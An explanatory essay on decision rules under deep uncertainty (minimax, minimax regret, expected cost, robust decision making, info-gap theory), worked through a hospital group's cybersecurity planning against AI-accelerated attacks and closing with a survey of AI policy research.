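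Testing a patch for too long is also risky. Grantham-Philips and colleagues cite a Google report that attackers use AI to study new patches and work out which flaws the patches repair. Attackers can do this once a patch is public, even while defenders are still testing it. A hospital might reasonably allow one day of testing for a system that faces the internet and two weeks for one that doesn't.

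### Whether any action is free of regret

Every action uses money or time that the group could have spent on something else, so choosing the wrong no-regret action is still a mistake. Suppose the group has $100,000 left, enough for only one of two no-regret actions. Better backups would save an expected $400,000 a year, and the second proof of identity would save $240,000. If the group bought the second proof of identity, it would be $160,000 worse off than if it had bought the backups.

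Staff time often runs out before money does. Stanciuc reports that Microsoft's October update fixed about 1,400 flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. If someone at the hospital group spends 15 minutes deciding whether each flaw matters, the work grows from about 43 hours to 350. The team's twelve people work roughly 1,900 hours a month in total, so this task would rise from 2% of their time to 18%. Advice to patch faster, watch the network more closely and rehearse for incidents may all be right, but the team may not have time to follow all of it.

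An economist would also ask why nobody had already taken an action that was always worth its cost. The Five Eyes agencies conceded that their advice was old. Hallegatte gave several reasons why such actions are not taken in climate adaptation, including lack of money, lack of information and legal obstacles. The hospital group has a legal obstacle, since only manufacturers may update many of its devices. Its security chief may also have an incentive not to patch, because people are more likely to notice when a patch stops the laboratory computers for a day than when it prevents an attack.

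Sometimes an action was neglected because it was never as good as it looked. The estimate may have left out retraining, for example, or the minute nurses lose at every login. The chief should therefore find out what held up a long-neglected action before calling it no-regret. If the board simply wasn't interested, a disputed announcement can change that. Kendall and Jarvis were asking for boards' attention when they told them to discuss the subject at their next meeting.

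No-regret actions can also leave too much of the risk in place. Suppose the group's no-regret actions together prevent 40% of serious attacks. If the claim was accurate, the monthly chance of a serious attack falls from 1.5% to 0.9%, and the chance of at least one in a year falls from 17% to 10%. That is still well above the 6% the group faced before AI changed the risk. An organisation that takes only no-regret actions may therefore be accepting a large risk without having decided to.

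Some larger measures are useful in many futures but expensive in all of them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose one in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to avoid disaster whatever course advanced AI takes, partly by making its AI industry more resilient and partly by developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. Such a plan doesn't require an accurate forecast of AI, but it would be so expensive that its supporters still have to show it is better than other uses of the money.

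For the hospital group, the equivalent is replacing old devices that can no longer receive updates. This takes a long time to arrange and costs a lot if the claim was wrong, so the group can't justify it as the safe choice. The table sorts this and seven other measures for the hospital group. A security chief elsewhere might reasonably sort some of them differently.

| Measure | Cost if the claim is wrong | Benefit if the claim is right | Ease of reversal |
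|---|---|---|---|
| Second proof of identity for remote logins | None overall, since it also stops ordinary attacks | Moderate | Easy |
| Offline backups and rehearsed recovery | Small or none | Large, however the attacker got in | Easy |
| Patching within 7 days, with a short test first | Moderate: part of the $1.5 million, plus some outages | Large | Easy to slow down again, but the money is gone |
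| Cutting old systems off from the rest of the network | Moderate: extra work for clinical staff | Large, because it also protects devices that nobody can patch | Fairly easy |
| Scanning the group's own code with AI | Small: staff time spent on false alarms | Moderate, if staff can fix what they find | Easy to stop, but a vendor may keep code it has received |
| Taking a website with a known flaw offline | High for each day it lasts | Large until staff fix the flaw | Easy |
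| Making published code private | Moderate: less reuse and outside checking | Small for code that others have copied, larger for new code | Harder the longer it lasts |
| Replacing unsupported medical devices early | High | Large | Very hard |

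## Choosing among actions when the probabilities are disputed

After the security chief has sorted the possible measures, the hospital group still has several packages it could reasonably buy, and none is best in every state. The chief has to choose one while the advisers disagree about how likely each state is. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such choices, and two careful people who apply different rules to the same figures can choose different packages.

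### The hospital group's cost table

The chief compares three options for the next 20 months. The group can carry on as it is. It can spend $3 million on baseline hardening, which combines faster patching, better backups, a second proof of identity and cutting old systems off from the network. Or it can spend $10 million, as much as its whole security budget for the period, on an emergency programme that adds early replacement of medical devices and round-the-clock monitoring.

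The table has three states. If the claim was overstated and attackers gain little from AI, the chance of a serious attack stays at 0.5% a month. If the trend continues without a jump, the chance averages 1.5%. If the claim was true and the ability spreads fast, it averages 5%. Each percentage point adds $8 million of expected damage over the period (0.01 × 20 × $40 million). Depending on the state, hardening prevents 50% to 58% of the damage, and the emergency programme prevents 75% to 85%. The total cost, in millions of dollars, is what the group spends plus the damage that remains.

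| Action | Claim overstated | Trend continues | Claim true, fast spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 4 | 12 | 40 |
| Baseline hardening | 5 | 8 | 21 |
| Emergency programme | 11 | 13 | 16 |

Hardening is a low-regret action rather than a no-regret one, because it costs $1 million more than carrying on if the claim was overstated. In the other states, it saves $4 million or $19 million.

Before applying any rule, the chief can eliminate dominated actions. One action dominates another if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), decision theorists agree on this step, and the hard part is choosing among the remaining actions. Here each action is the best in one column, so all three remain.

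### The lowest worst-case cost

The statistician Abraham Wald studied the rule of choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad. The highest cost in each row is 40 for carrying on, 21 for hardening and 16 for the emergency programme, so a chief following this rule would choose the emergency programme. Wald thought the rule reasonable for someone who has no probabilities for the states.

Another statistician, Leonard Savage, called the rule "ultrapessimistic" in 1951 and complained that it can make evidence useless. The economist Charles Manski gives a medical example in *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*. A doctor knows how often an old treatment works but not how often a new one does. No trial result can completely exclude the possibility that the new treatment is worse, so a doctor who follows the worst-case rule keeps using the old one. *Decision Theory for Treatment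 Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) proves a similar result for a wider class of problems, in which the rule preserves the status quo whatever the data.

In the hospital group's table, the status quo has the worst outcome, so the rule favours spending instead. But the rule again takes no account of evidence about how likely each state is. Suppose new tests cut the chance of fast spread to one in a thousand, with the other two states equally likely. The emergency programme would then cost $12 million on average and hardening $6.5 million, but the worst-case rule would still favour the emergency programme because fast spread remains in the table.

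The choice therefore depends heavily on which states are in the table. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, warn that planners who use such rules to avoid arbitrary probabilities often rely on an equally arbitrary handful of scenarios. Suppose one adviser adds a state in which attackers get through every defence and do $60 million of damage. The total cost in that state is $60 million for carrying on, $63 million for hardening and $70 million for the emergency programme. Carrying on now has the lowest worst-case cost, so the choice moves from the most expensive action to the cheapest, only because money spent on defence would be wasted in the added state.

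The rule's defenders can reply that some losses are so bad that nothing else matters. But the cells in the table are averages. If the group would close after losing more than $20 million, choosing an action with 16 in the last column over one with 21 would not ensure its survival, because a single successful attack costs $40 million under any of the three actions. For a group that could not survive one, the relevant figures are the chances of suffering at least one successful attack in the fast-spread state, which are about 64% for carrying on, 37% for hardening and 14% for the emergency programme.

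### Minimax regret

Savage suggested looking at regret instead. The chief subtracts the lowest cost in each column (4, 8 and 16) from every entry in that column. The difference is the action's regret, or how much more it costs than the best action for that state. The minimax regret rule is to choose the action whose largest regret is smallest.

| Action | Claim overstated | Trend continues | Claim true, fast spread | Largest regret |
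|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 4 | 24 | 24 |
| Baseline hardening | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Emergency programme | 7 | 5 | 0 | 7 |

The chief would choose hardening, which is never more than $5 million worse than the best action. For Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, the rule's main attraction is that an action whose largest regret is small is close to the best in every state. Anderson and Zachary describe how Britain's National Grid used the rule each year to help decide which reinforcements of the electricity network to start. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applied it to climate policy, choosing the policy with the lowest largest regret across 100 versions of its model.

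Minimax regret works better than the worst-case rule when the unstoppable attack is included. The regrets in that column are 0, 3 and 10, so hardening still has the smallest maximum regret, at 5. Under minimax regret, a disaster that is about equally bad whatever the group does has little influence on the choice. Anderson and Zachary also compared the two rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing each loss at random between 0 and 1. Minimax regret led to an average loss of 0.329, about 4% lower than the 0.343 under the worst-case rule.

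The choice still depends on the list of states. If the chief adds an even faster spread, in which the chance of attack reaches 6.5% a month, the costs in the new column are 52, 26 and 18. Hardening's largest regret rises to 8, so the emergency programme, whose largest regret is 7, becomes the choice.

Anderson and Zachary suggest, as a partial remedy, labelling some states as extreme versions of a core state and requiring each extreme to be no more likely than its core. The chief then compares each action's worst average regret under this restriction. For hardening, the worst case is an even split between fast spread and its extreme version, which gives (5 + 8) / 2 = 6.5. The emergency programme's figure is still 7, so the chief goes back to hardening. This requires a judgement about likelihood, but a much weaker one than a full set of probabilities.

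#### Options that nobody would choose

Under minimax regret, adding an option that nobody chooses can change the choice among the others. The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954, and it is still the best known.

Suppose a broker offers the hospital group an insurance policy that costs $9 million and pays out $12 million if attacks surge nationally. Combined with the emergency programme, the total costs would be $20 million, $22 million and $13 million. The group has little reason to buy the policy. The combination has a higher worst cost than the programme alone, its largest regret is $16 million, and adding the policy lowers the expected cost only if the chance of fast spread is above 75%.

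However, the insured programme would be the cheapest option under fast spread, so it lowers the benchmark in that column from 16 to 13. This raises hardening's regret there from 5 to 8 and the emergency programme's from 0 to 3. The emergency programme's largest regret is still 7, which occurs if the claim was overstated. The chief would now switch from hardening to the emergency programme because of an insurance policy that the group will not buy. A company selling the emergency programme might benefit if someone proposed that policy, and Anderson and Zachary warn that firms could manipulate public planning in this way.

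Manski's *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) replies that Chernoff never explained why a reasonable rule must ignore such options. Manski judges the change by whether it harms the decision-maker, and a unique minimax regret choice is never dominated. Nehring, another economist, goes further, arguing that a choice meant to be robust should depend on what else is available.

This reply is good if the group could actually buy the policy, because hardening would then leave it $8 million short of the best it could have done under fast spread. If the policy is a decoy, the chief should remove it. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) sets out the conditions someone must accept to use a version of the rule. One is that an option can't change the choice among the others unless it would be strictly the best in some state. To find decoys, the chief therefore only has to check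 the options that are cheapest in at least one column.

Removing this problem means giving up the rule. Anderson and Zachary prove that, with three or more options, any continuous regret-based rule that is unaffected by irrelevant options amounts to minimising expected cost for some set of probabilities.

They also show that the regret rule can lead to different choices when two projects are considered together instead of separately. In their example, the projects are identical. Doing either one causes a loss of 3 in one scenario, and skipping it causes a loss of 4 in the other. Considered separately, each project should go ahead, because 3 is less than 4. Considered together, doing both could cause a loss of 6 and doing neither a loss of 8, so the rule favors doing just one, which could cause a loss of at most 4. The worst-case rule has the same fault. This is why the chief's table compares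 whole packages instead of assessing patching, backups and monitoring one at a time.

### Expected cost

The standard rule weights each cost by the probability of its state. Let p be the probability that the claim was true and the ability spreads fast, and suppose for now that the other two states are equally likely. The expected costs, in millions of dollars, are:

- carry on: 8 + 32p
- baseline hardening: 6.5 + 14.5p
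- emergency programme: 12 + 4p

Hardening has a lower expected cost than carrying on, whatever the chance of fast spread (p). It also has a lower expected cost than the emergency programme if p is below about 52%, the point at which 6.5 + 14.5p = 12 + 4p. Two advisers who put p at 10% and 45% disagree a great deal about Mythos Preview, but both should choose hardening.

Assuming that the other two states are equally likely matters little here, because the point at which the emergency programme becomes cheaper stays between 50% and 55% however the chief divides the remaining probability. The case for carrying on is more sensitive to the probabilities. It requires a probability above 80% that the claim was overstated and attackers gain little, and even that is not enough if the chance of fast spread is 5% or more.

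The obvious objection is that people disagree about p. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) describe the worry behind much of the work on deep uncertainty, which is that an action that is best according to one person's estimate of the probabilities may be disastrous, on average, under others that the evidence also allows. They quote the philosopher John Broome, whose answer for climate policy is to "stick with expected value theory, since it is very well founded", and do one's best with the probabilities.

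Broome is referring to axioms, including Savage's from 1954. Anyone whose choices satisfy them must act as if minimising expected loss, or a version of it adjusted for dislike of risk, under some assignment of probabilities. Every other rule breaks at least one of these axioms in some cases. This is a serious argument for using probabilities, but it doesn't determine which ones to use.

Giving every state an equal probability makes the choice of action depend on how the states are divided. With three states, the probability of fast spread, p, is one-third and hardening is cheapest, at $11.3 million against $13.3 million for the emergency programme. If an adviser splits fast spread into three states, according to whether attackers get the ability from open-weight models, stolen models or a rival developer, there are five states and p rises to three-fifths. The emergency programme then becomes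 cheaper than hardening, without any new evidence about attackers.

For the hospital group, a better reply to the objection is that the advisers only need to agree on whether p is above or below 52%, and a mistake costs little when p is near that point. If the chief buys hardening when the right probability is 60%, the expected loss is $0.8 million. The remaining dispute matters only if some advisers have good reasons for putting p well above 52%.

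### The worst expected cost over a range

Sometimes the evidence supports a range of probabilities but no single number within it. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) starts from an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones, and another holds 100 black and red balls in an unknown mixture. People can win $100 by correctly betting on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn. Many don't care which colour they bet on, but prefer to bet on the first urn.

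No single probability explains this. If they thought black less likely than one half in the second urn, they should be happy to bet on red there. Their choices make sense if they think the chance of black there could be anywhere from 30% to 70% and judge each bet by its worst expected winnings. A bet on either colour is then worth $30 in the second urn and $50 in the first.

This rule is to calculate each action's expected loss for every probability in the range, then choose the action whose highest expected loss is lowest. Gilboa and Schmeidler derived it by weakening one of the standard axioms and adding one for aversion to uncertainty. Under the added axiom, a person who is indifferent between two bets considers a mixture of them at least as good as either, since one bet may hedge the other.

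For the hospital group, expected costs rise with p in every row, so each row's highest cost is at the top of the range. The table uses two ranges for p and again treats the other states as equally likely.

| Action | Worst expected cost, p from 10% to 40% | Worst expected cost, p from 10% to 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 20.8 | 30.4 |
| Baseline hardening | 12.3 | 16.7 |
| Emergency programme | 13.6 | 14.8 |

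The chief would buy hardening under the narrower range and the emergency programme under the wider one, and the choice changes when the top of the range passes 52%. The rule becomes ordinary expected cost if the range shrinks to a single number, and Wald's rule if the range includes every possible set of probabilities. The chief can use the nested ranges from the discussion of confidence to decide how wide the range should be. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) notes that adding or removing an option never changes how the rule ranks the others, so the rule also avoids Chernoff's objection.

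Mogensen and Thorstad, who study plans judged by whether they are good enough in many futures, object that this rule gives the most extreme probabilities too much influence. In the wider range, hardening is cheaper for every value of p from 10% to 52%, which is seven-tenths of the range. But the choice depends only on the top value, 70%, so the chief would make the same choice if the range were 69% to 70%.

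Mogensen and Thorstad also see a difficulty with their own objection. To say that most of the range favours hardening, someone has to measure the range, and treating all its values as equally likely looks like assigning probabilities to probabilities. Savage had pointed out that this leads back to a single number. If every value from 10% to 70% is equally likely, the average is 40%, and the chief could have used 40% from the start. One possible reply is that no value in the range is the correct one, so a measure of the range is not a probability. Mogensen and Thorstad are not sure how many people this will persuade.

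The objection does show that the chief should have the advisers focus on the evidence for the high end of the range. Under this rule, the low end has no effect on the hospital group's choice, so the advisers would waste time arguing over whether it should be 5% or 10%.

### Which rule suits which decision

Expected cost works well for decisions that an organisation makes often, such as whether to hold a patch for a day of testing, if it can recover from mistakes, because good and bad luck tend to average out. It also works for a large decision if every credible probability falls on the same side of the point where the choice changes.

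When the advisers agree on a range of probabilities but not on a single number, and the group would give up some expected benefit to avoid relying on a guess, it is reasonable to choose the action whose worst expected loss across that range is lowest. This rule requires an upper end of the range that someone can defend.

Minimax regret suits a single large decision when people can agree on the possible states but not on their probabilities. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommend it for elected politicians, who may have to justify a decision later. Anderson and Zachary add that public bodies like it because a fixed procedure without probabilities protects them from accusations of favouritism. Both advantages depend on fixing the states and options before anyone calculates the regrets. For example, a government agency choosing which hospitals must replace old equipment could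 publish the table of states and options and ask suppliers for objections before calculating the regrets.

The worst-case rule is for decisions where the loss would be irreversible, the worst state is plausible, and the action would reduce the loss. A hospital might use it to decide whether to keep its intensive-care machines working during an attack, and use expected cost for its office computers. All these rules require someone to list the actions and states first, as Helgeson points out, and none can select an action that is missing from the table.

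If the hospital group could survive a $40 million attack, hardening is the best-supported choice for the whole group. Minimax regret favours it. Expected cost also favours it for any chance of fast spread up to 50%, unless the chief is more than 80% sure that the claim was overstated and attackers gain little. A chief who wants more protection can buy the emergency programme for only some of the hospitals. Manski finds that a planner who uses minimax regret and can treat people differently will divide them between two treatments when nobody knows which is better.

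Suppose two of the six hospitals, each with an equal share of the costs, get the emergency programme and the other four get hardening. The total costs become 7, 9.7 and 19.3, and the largest regret falls from 5 to 3.3. Manski's result assumes that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome, but on a shared network an attacker who gets into one of the four hospitals could reach the two with better protection. The group would have to separate the hospitals' networks before it could count on the lower regret.

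## Testing a plan against many futures

All the rules in the previous section used a table with three states, and adding a fourth sometimes changed the choice. Robust decision making (RDM) replaces the short list of states with hundreds or thousands of simulated futures to find the conditions in which each plan fails. Robert Lempert and colleagues developed it around 2000 at RAND, an American research organisation. Lempert writes in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025) that RDM aims to produce better decisions rather than better predictions.

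The method grew out of an argument at RAND over models that nobody could validate. When a British fleet sailed for the Falkland Islands in 1982, staff who distrusted RAND's combat simulations challenged the modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying their models gave insight rather than predictions. RDM makes that answer more specific, because a model that can't predict the future may still show what a plan depends on.

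### How the method works

An RDM study has five steps, and analysts often go back to an earlier one:

1. The people with a stake in the decision list their goals, the actions open to them and the uncertainties they can't control. Analysts build a model that connects the three.
2. Analysts run each plan through the model many times, using a different combination of values for the uncertainties each time.
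3. A program searches the results for the conditions that best separate failures from successes. This step is known as scenario discovery.
4. Everyone looks for changes that would repair the plan, and the analysts test it again.
5. The decision-makers compare what the remaining plans cost and where each one still fails.

The second step needs careful sampling, because testing every combination of 30 uncertainties with ten possible values each would take 10^30 runs. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025), a study of how greener cities affect stress, uses a Latin hypercube, which divides the range of each uncertainty into equal slices and takes one value from every slice, so even 100 runs cover each range evenly. The study then uses the failures it has found to decide where to sample next.

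A common program for scenario discovery starts with all the futures and repeatedly trims off a thin slice that contains few failures, until most of the remaining futures are failures. It produces a simple description, such as "fast progress and a short lag", that a board can discuss.

Robust decision making (RDM) leaves the final choice of strategy to people. As Mogensen and Thorstad note, Lempert and colleagues wrote that RDM "does not determine the best strategy" but reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs.

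### A study of carbon taxes and subsidies

Mogensen and Thorstad illustrate the method with a 2000 study by David Robalino and Lempert. Economists generally favour a tax on carbon emissions. Robalino and Lempert asked when a government should also subsidise low-carbon technology, and compared a tax, a subsidy, both together and neither.

Their model simulated many energy users who chose between cleaner and dirtier technologies, learned from one another about new ones, and could make a technology cheaper by adopting it. A search program looked for combinations of the model's 30 uncertain inputs that were as different as possible but still reproduced the economic growth and energy use of 1950 to 2000. It produced 1,611 futures that fitted the same past but whose emissions in the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten.

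The tax alone and the combined policy consistently did better than the other two. The choice between them depended mainly on five inputs, four governing how easily new technology spreads and one setting the damage from climate change. The tax alone was better if technology spread easily or the damage was small, and the combination was better in most other futures. Leaving out a useful subsidy cost far more than the small amount lost by adding an unnecessary one.

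Robalino and Lempert then mapped which policy was better for each pair of probabilities, one for obstacles to the spread of technology and one for serious climate damage. People who disagreed about the probabilities could find their own positions on the map and see whether their disagreement changed which policy was better. Finally, a program varied the inputs that the analysis had held fixed, searching for futures that would overturn the result. It found none, though it ran for most of the time the two researchers spent writing their paper. That is reassuring about those inputs, but all 1,611 futures came from one model of how technology spreads, so a mistake in the model's structure would have affected them all.

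### Testing the hospital group's patching plan

The hospital group can use a spreadsheet to apply the same steps to its patching programme. Its goal is to install each patch before attackers can exploit the flaw, and its options are to patch within 14, 7 or 3 days. The two uncertainties are d, the doubling time of AI capability, and L, the number of months by which attackers' tools lag behind the best models.

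Suppose an attacker with today's best models needs 30 days from a flaw's disclosure to exploit it, and that this time halves whenever capability doubles. In 12 months, attackers will have tools as good as the best models of month 12 − L. The number of days they need will then be:

T = 30 / 2^((12 − L)/d)

The 7-day plan fails when T is less than 7, which happens when (12 − L)/d exceeds about 2.1. If attackers have no lag, the plan fails for any doubling time below about 5.7 months. At the AI Security Institute's February estimate of 4.7 months, attackers with no lag would need 5 days. Attackers four months behind would need 9 days, so the plan would work against them. Attackers who rely on open-weight models lag by roughly four months or more, but those with illegally resold access to commercial models may have almost no lag.

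The chief can build a small set of futures by combining doubling times of 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 months with lags of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 months. The 7-day plan fails in 6 of these 36 futures, and all six have fast progress and a short lag. If the chief describes the failures as futures with a doubling time of at most 5 months and a lag of at most 4, the description covers all six, but also three futures in which the plan works. Lowering the limits to 4 months and 2 months excludes those three but misses two of the failures. The wider description is the better warning, since a false alarm here does less harm than a missed failure.

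The table compares the three plans. Its last column uses the earlier estimate that each round of patches has an expected outage cost of $2,500 if staff test it first.

| Plan | Fails with no lag if the doubling time is below | Fails with a 4-month lag if the doubling time is below | Failures in 36 futures | Expected cost of outages per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch within 14 days | 10.9 months | 7.3 months | 21 | $65,000 |
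| Patch within 7 days | 5.7 months | 3.8 months | 6 | $130,000 |
| Patch within 3 days | 3.6 months | 2.4 months | 2 | $305,000 |

The 14-day plan is cheap but fails in more than half of the futures. The 3-day plan fails in only two, and in one of those it misses by about half an hour. The chief should therefore consider the size of each failure as well as the count. But the 3-day plan's outage cost is more than double the 7-day plan's, and staff may not have time to test patches properly at that pace.

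In the model, faster patching also adds little time before a plan fails. A plan to patch within P days works until month L + d × log₂(30/P), so halving P adds exactly one doubling time. If the doubling time is 4.7 months, patching within 3 days instead of 7 adds less than six months. With no lag, the 7-day plan would fail just before month ten, and the group needs the first four months to get it working.

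Any fixed patching time therefore eventually fails if capability keeps doubling. The plan also needs measures that help even when an attacker arrives before the patch, and the $3 million hardening package already includes some. The package's faster patching would still be useful, because "failure" in this model means that a capable attacker could arrive first, and many flaws will never attract one that quickly.

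The halving rule is an assumption, so the chief should vary it as well. The 7-day plan works in all 36 futures if the time to exploit a flaw halves once for every two doublings of capability, but it fails in 16 if that time halves three times. The chief would probably learn more from records of how soon attackers exploit newly disclosed flaws than from another estimate of the doubling time.

### How wrong an estimate can be

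In RDM, someone has to choose a range for each uncertainty. Info-gap theory, which Yakov Ben-Haim of the Technion in Israel developed for engineering, instead starts from a single best estimate. Ben-Haim explains in *Info-Gap Economics* (2008) that the analyst then asks "how wrong can we be" and still get an acceptable outcome.

The analyst sets a target and draws wider and wider ranges around the estimate. A plan's robustness is the size of the widest range in which the plan meets the target everywhere. If a plan's cost rises in a straight line with the uncertain quantity, the formula is:

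robustness = (target − cost at the best estimate) / (rise in cost per unit of error)

Suppose the hospital group's best estimate of the chance of fast spread is 20%, and its board will accept an expected total cost of up to $13 million. In the earlier table, with the other two states equally likely, hardening costs $9.4 million at that estimate, and its cost rises by $14.5 million as the chance goes from 0 to 100%. Its robustness, meaning how far the true chance can exceed the estimate before the plan costs more than $13 million, is (13 − 9.4)/14.5 = 0.25. Hardening therefore stays within the limit up to a 45% chance of fast spread. The emergency programme costs $12.8 million at the estimate, and its cost rises by $4 million over the same range. Its robustness is (13 − 12.8)/4 = 0.05, so it exceeds the limit if the chance is above 25%. Carrying on costs $14.4 million at the estimate, which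 is already over the limit, so its robustness is zero.

If the board accepts $15 million instead, the emergency programme becomes the more robust plan. It meets the target up to a chance of 75%, while hardening now does so only up to 59%. Ben-Haim shows that such reversals happen when the plan that looks better at the best estimate is also more sensitive to error. The board therefore has to set its target before it can compare the plans' robustness.

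None of this requires a probability for each possible error. Ben-Haim proves that in some cases the more robust plan is also more likely to succeed, even if nobody knows the probabilities. The hospital group's choice is one of those cases, because with the $13 million target, hardening succeeds whenever the emergency programme does, and also when the chance of fast spread is between 25% and 45%.

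#### The dispute over info-gap theory

The theory's most persistent critic, Moshe Sniedovich, compares it on his web page *Voodoo Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* to a treasure hunt in which the searcher looks around Brisbane because of a wild guess, although the treasure could be in Melbourne or the Simpson Desert. When an estimate could be badly wrong, a plan that works near it may still fail at the true value. Sniedovich (2012) made a similar case in *Fooled by Local Robustness*, published in a risk analysis journal.

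The criticism matters little in the hospital group's example, because each plan's cost rises steadily with the chance of fast spread. Hardening meets the $13 million target up to a 45% chance, whether the best estimate is 5% or 20%. The criticism matters more when a plan can fail close to the estimate but work further away. Suppose the best estimate of a doubling time is 5 months. One plan fails only if the doubling time is between 5.5 and 6 months, and another fails whenever it is more than one month from the estimate. Under info-gap theory, the first plan has a robustness of half a month and the second has a robustness of one month, so the second ranks higher, although the first works for almost every doubling time. Testing both plans against a wide set of simulated futures would reveal this difference. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2009) includes a similar example.

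The result can also depend on how the analyst measures error, as the philosopher Jan Sprenger points out in a passage quoted in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011). In the patching example, a one-month error in the doubling time usually matters more than a one-month error in the lag, so the analyst has to decide how to scale the two errors before setting a range around the estimates.

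Sniedovich also argues that info-gap theory is a version of Wald's worst-case rule. Ben-Haim maintains that the theory assumes no worst case, because its ranges widen without limit. Both are partly right, since the calculation looks for the worst outcome within each range but doesn't require the analyst to decide in advance how wide the range should be. Ferson and Tucker, whom *Voodoo Decision-Making* quotes, called the "voodoo" label unfair and thought some of the criticism missed the theory's purpose. But they accepted that the theory resembles Wald's rule and that it can't deal with uncertainty about whether the model itself is right.

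The hospital group can use info-gap theory to quickly check a single doubtful number. When several numbers are doubtful or a plan might fail in unexpected places, the chief should test the plan against a wide set of futures.

### Whether "good enough" is a good rule

People who use RDM often recommend robust satisficing, choosing a plan that is good enough across many futures, even if another plan would be better in the most likely one. Mogensen and Thorstad examined whether this is a sound rule.

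A record of success would be the simplest defence of the method, but it is young and many of the policies it has informed will take decades to show results. Mogensen and Thorstad conclude that the case for it has to rest mainly on argument. *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* treats the methods for deep uncertainty as rules of thumb that organisations can use for many kinds of decision. If that is right, evidence about results matters a great deal. Some of that evidence could come sooner from computer security than from climate policy, since a hospital finds out within months whether attackers are exploiting flaws faster than it patches them.

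#### Counting futures

Counting futures may also reintroduce probabilities that no one has defended. Anyone who calls the 7-day plan good because it works in 30 of 36 futures is treating those futures as equally likely. If the chief had listed only doubling times of 3, 4 and 5 months, the plan would have failed in a third of the futures instead of a sixth.

Mogensen and Thorstad think this problem is harder to avoid for futures than for ranges of probabilities, because exactly one future will come true. The hospital group can avoid it by relying on the failing region instead of the count. With no lag, the 7-day plan fails below 5.7 months whichever futures the chief lists.

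#### Why not choose the plan that is best most often?

A plan could also count as robust if it is the best one in more futures than any other plan. Mogensen and Thorstad compare that rule to an ordinary election, in which each voter picks one candidate. If 60% of voters prefer a combined tax and subsidy and 40% prefer a tax alone, the combination wins. But if the ballot lists two versions of the combination and its supporters split evenly between them, each version gets 30% and the tax alone wins, even though most voters prefer either version to it.

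Robust satisficing is more like approval voting, in which voters support every candidate they find acceptable. Supporters of the combination can approve both versions of it, so adding a second version doesn't make the tax win. This matters for planning because analysts can split almost any policy into several versions.

The protection depends on a fixed standard for "good enough". RDM studies often use low regret as the standard, so an option nobody would choose, like the insurance policy in the previous section, can change the result. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed threshold, especially for catastrophes, because a disaster is no less severe when every alternative was equally bad. The patching test has a fixed threshold, since the patch must arrive before the attacker can use the flaw.

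Someone still has to set the threshold, and that choice can decide the result. In the hospital group's cost table, if a total cost of up to $16 million is good enough, the emergency programme passes in all three states and hardening in two. If the limit is $10 million, hardening passes in two, carrying on in one and the emergency programme in none. The rule also ranks two plans equally if they pass in the same number of states, even when one is cheaper in every state. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest adding a separate rule against choosing dominated plans like the more expensive one. They also concede that other voting systems might do better than approval voting, so their argument doesn't establish that "good enough" is the best standard.

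#### Protection against a simple model

Robust rules may also guard against trusting a simple model too much. Suppose ten plans would cost the same, but a model misjudges each one's cost by a random amount, with a standard deviation of $2 million. The plan that looks cheapest will on average look about $3.1 million cheaper than it really is, because the chief has picked the plan whose cost the model underestimated most. Statisticians call this the optimiser's curse. If a plan has to do acceptably well in many different models, it is less likely to be chosen because of one lucky error.

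This is a good argument for using many models, but a weaker one for settling for "good enough". Averaging each plan's cost over the same models would also cancel much of the random error. Neither approach helps with a mistake that all the models share. If every model is built on the false assumption that the time to exploit a flaw halves with each doubling of capability, running more of them won't correct it. A safety margin, like the extra width of Copenhagen's drains, gives some protection against such mistakes. For example, the hospital group could aim to patch internet-facing systems in 3 days when its model estimates that 7 would be enough.

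### How far AI policy has used these methods

Analysts have used RDM to plan water supplies for the Colorado River basin and for four cities in North Carolina. Much of the 2026 work on AI policy recommends RDM or something close to it, but does not run a full study.

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that AI developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect what to do if prevention fails. Mengesha recommends using RDM instead of relying on contested forecasts, and proposes a public registry of crisis scenarios. Developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file their planned responses in advance, so the registry's staff could find gaps and conflicts between them. Mengesha didn't simulate how the registry would perform.

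*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) starts from the methods American and British agencies use to decide which emergency capabilities a country needs. It proposes that governments prioritize capabilities that are valuable in many AI futures or that protect cheaply against the most severe ones. It suggests RDM as one way to choose them, and warns that governments may otherwise react to whichever risk is getting attention.

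Other work has the same aim but considers fewer futures. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, wants public bodies to have rules that stay usable whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates, but does not test the proposed framework. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), from RAND, advises decision-makers to use forecasts to organise scenarios instead of planning around a single date.

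RAND has also tested decisions with people instead of simulations. Girven describes 52 two-hour sessions, each using one of nine crisis scenarios about highly capable AI, with about 13 players per session and more than 1,400 player hours in total. Players can think of responses that no modeller would have included, but nine scenarios are too few to show exactly where a policy starts to fail. Two papers come closer to doing that. *Stress-testing university AI governance* (2026) proposes a method for finding where university rules on AI fail, and *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) applies simulation to AI policy more broadly.

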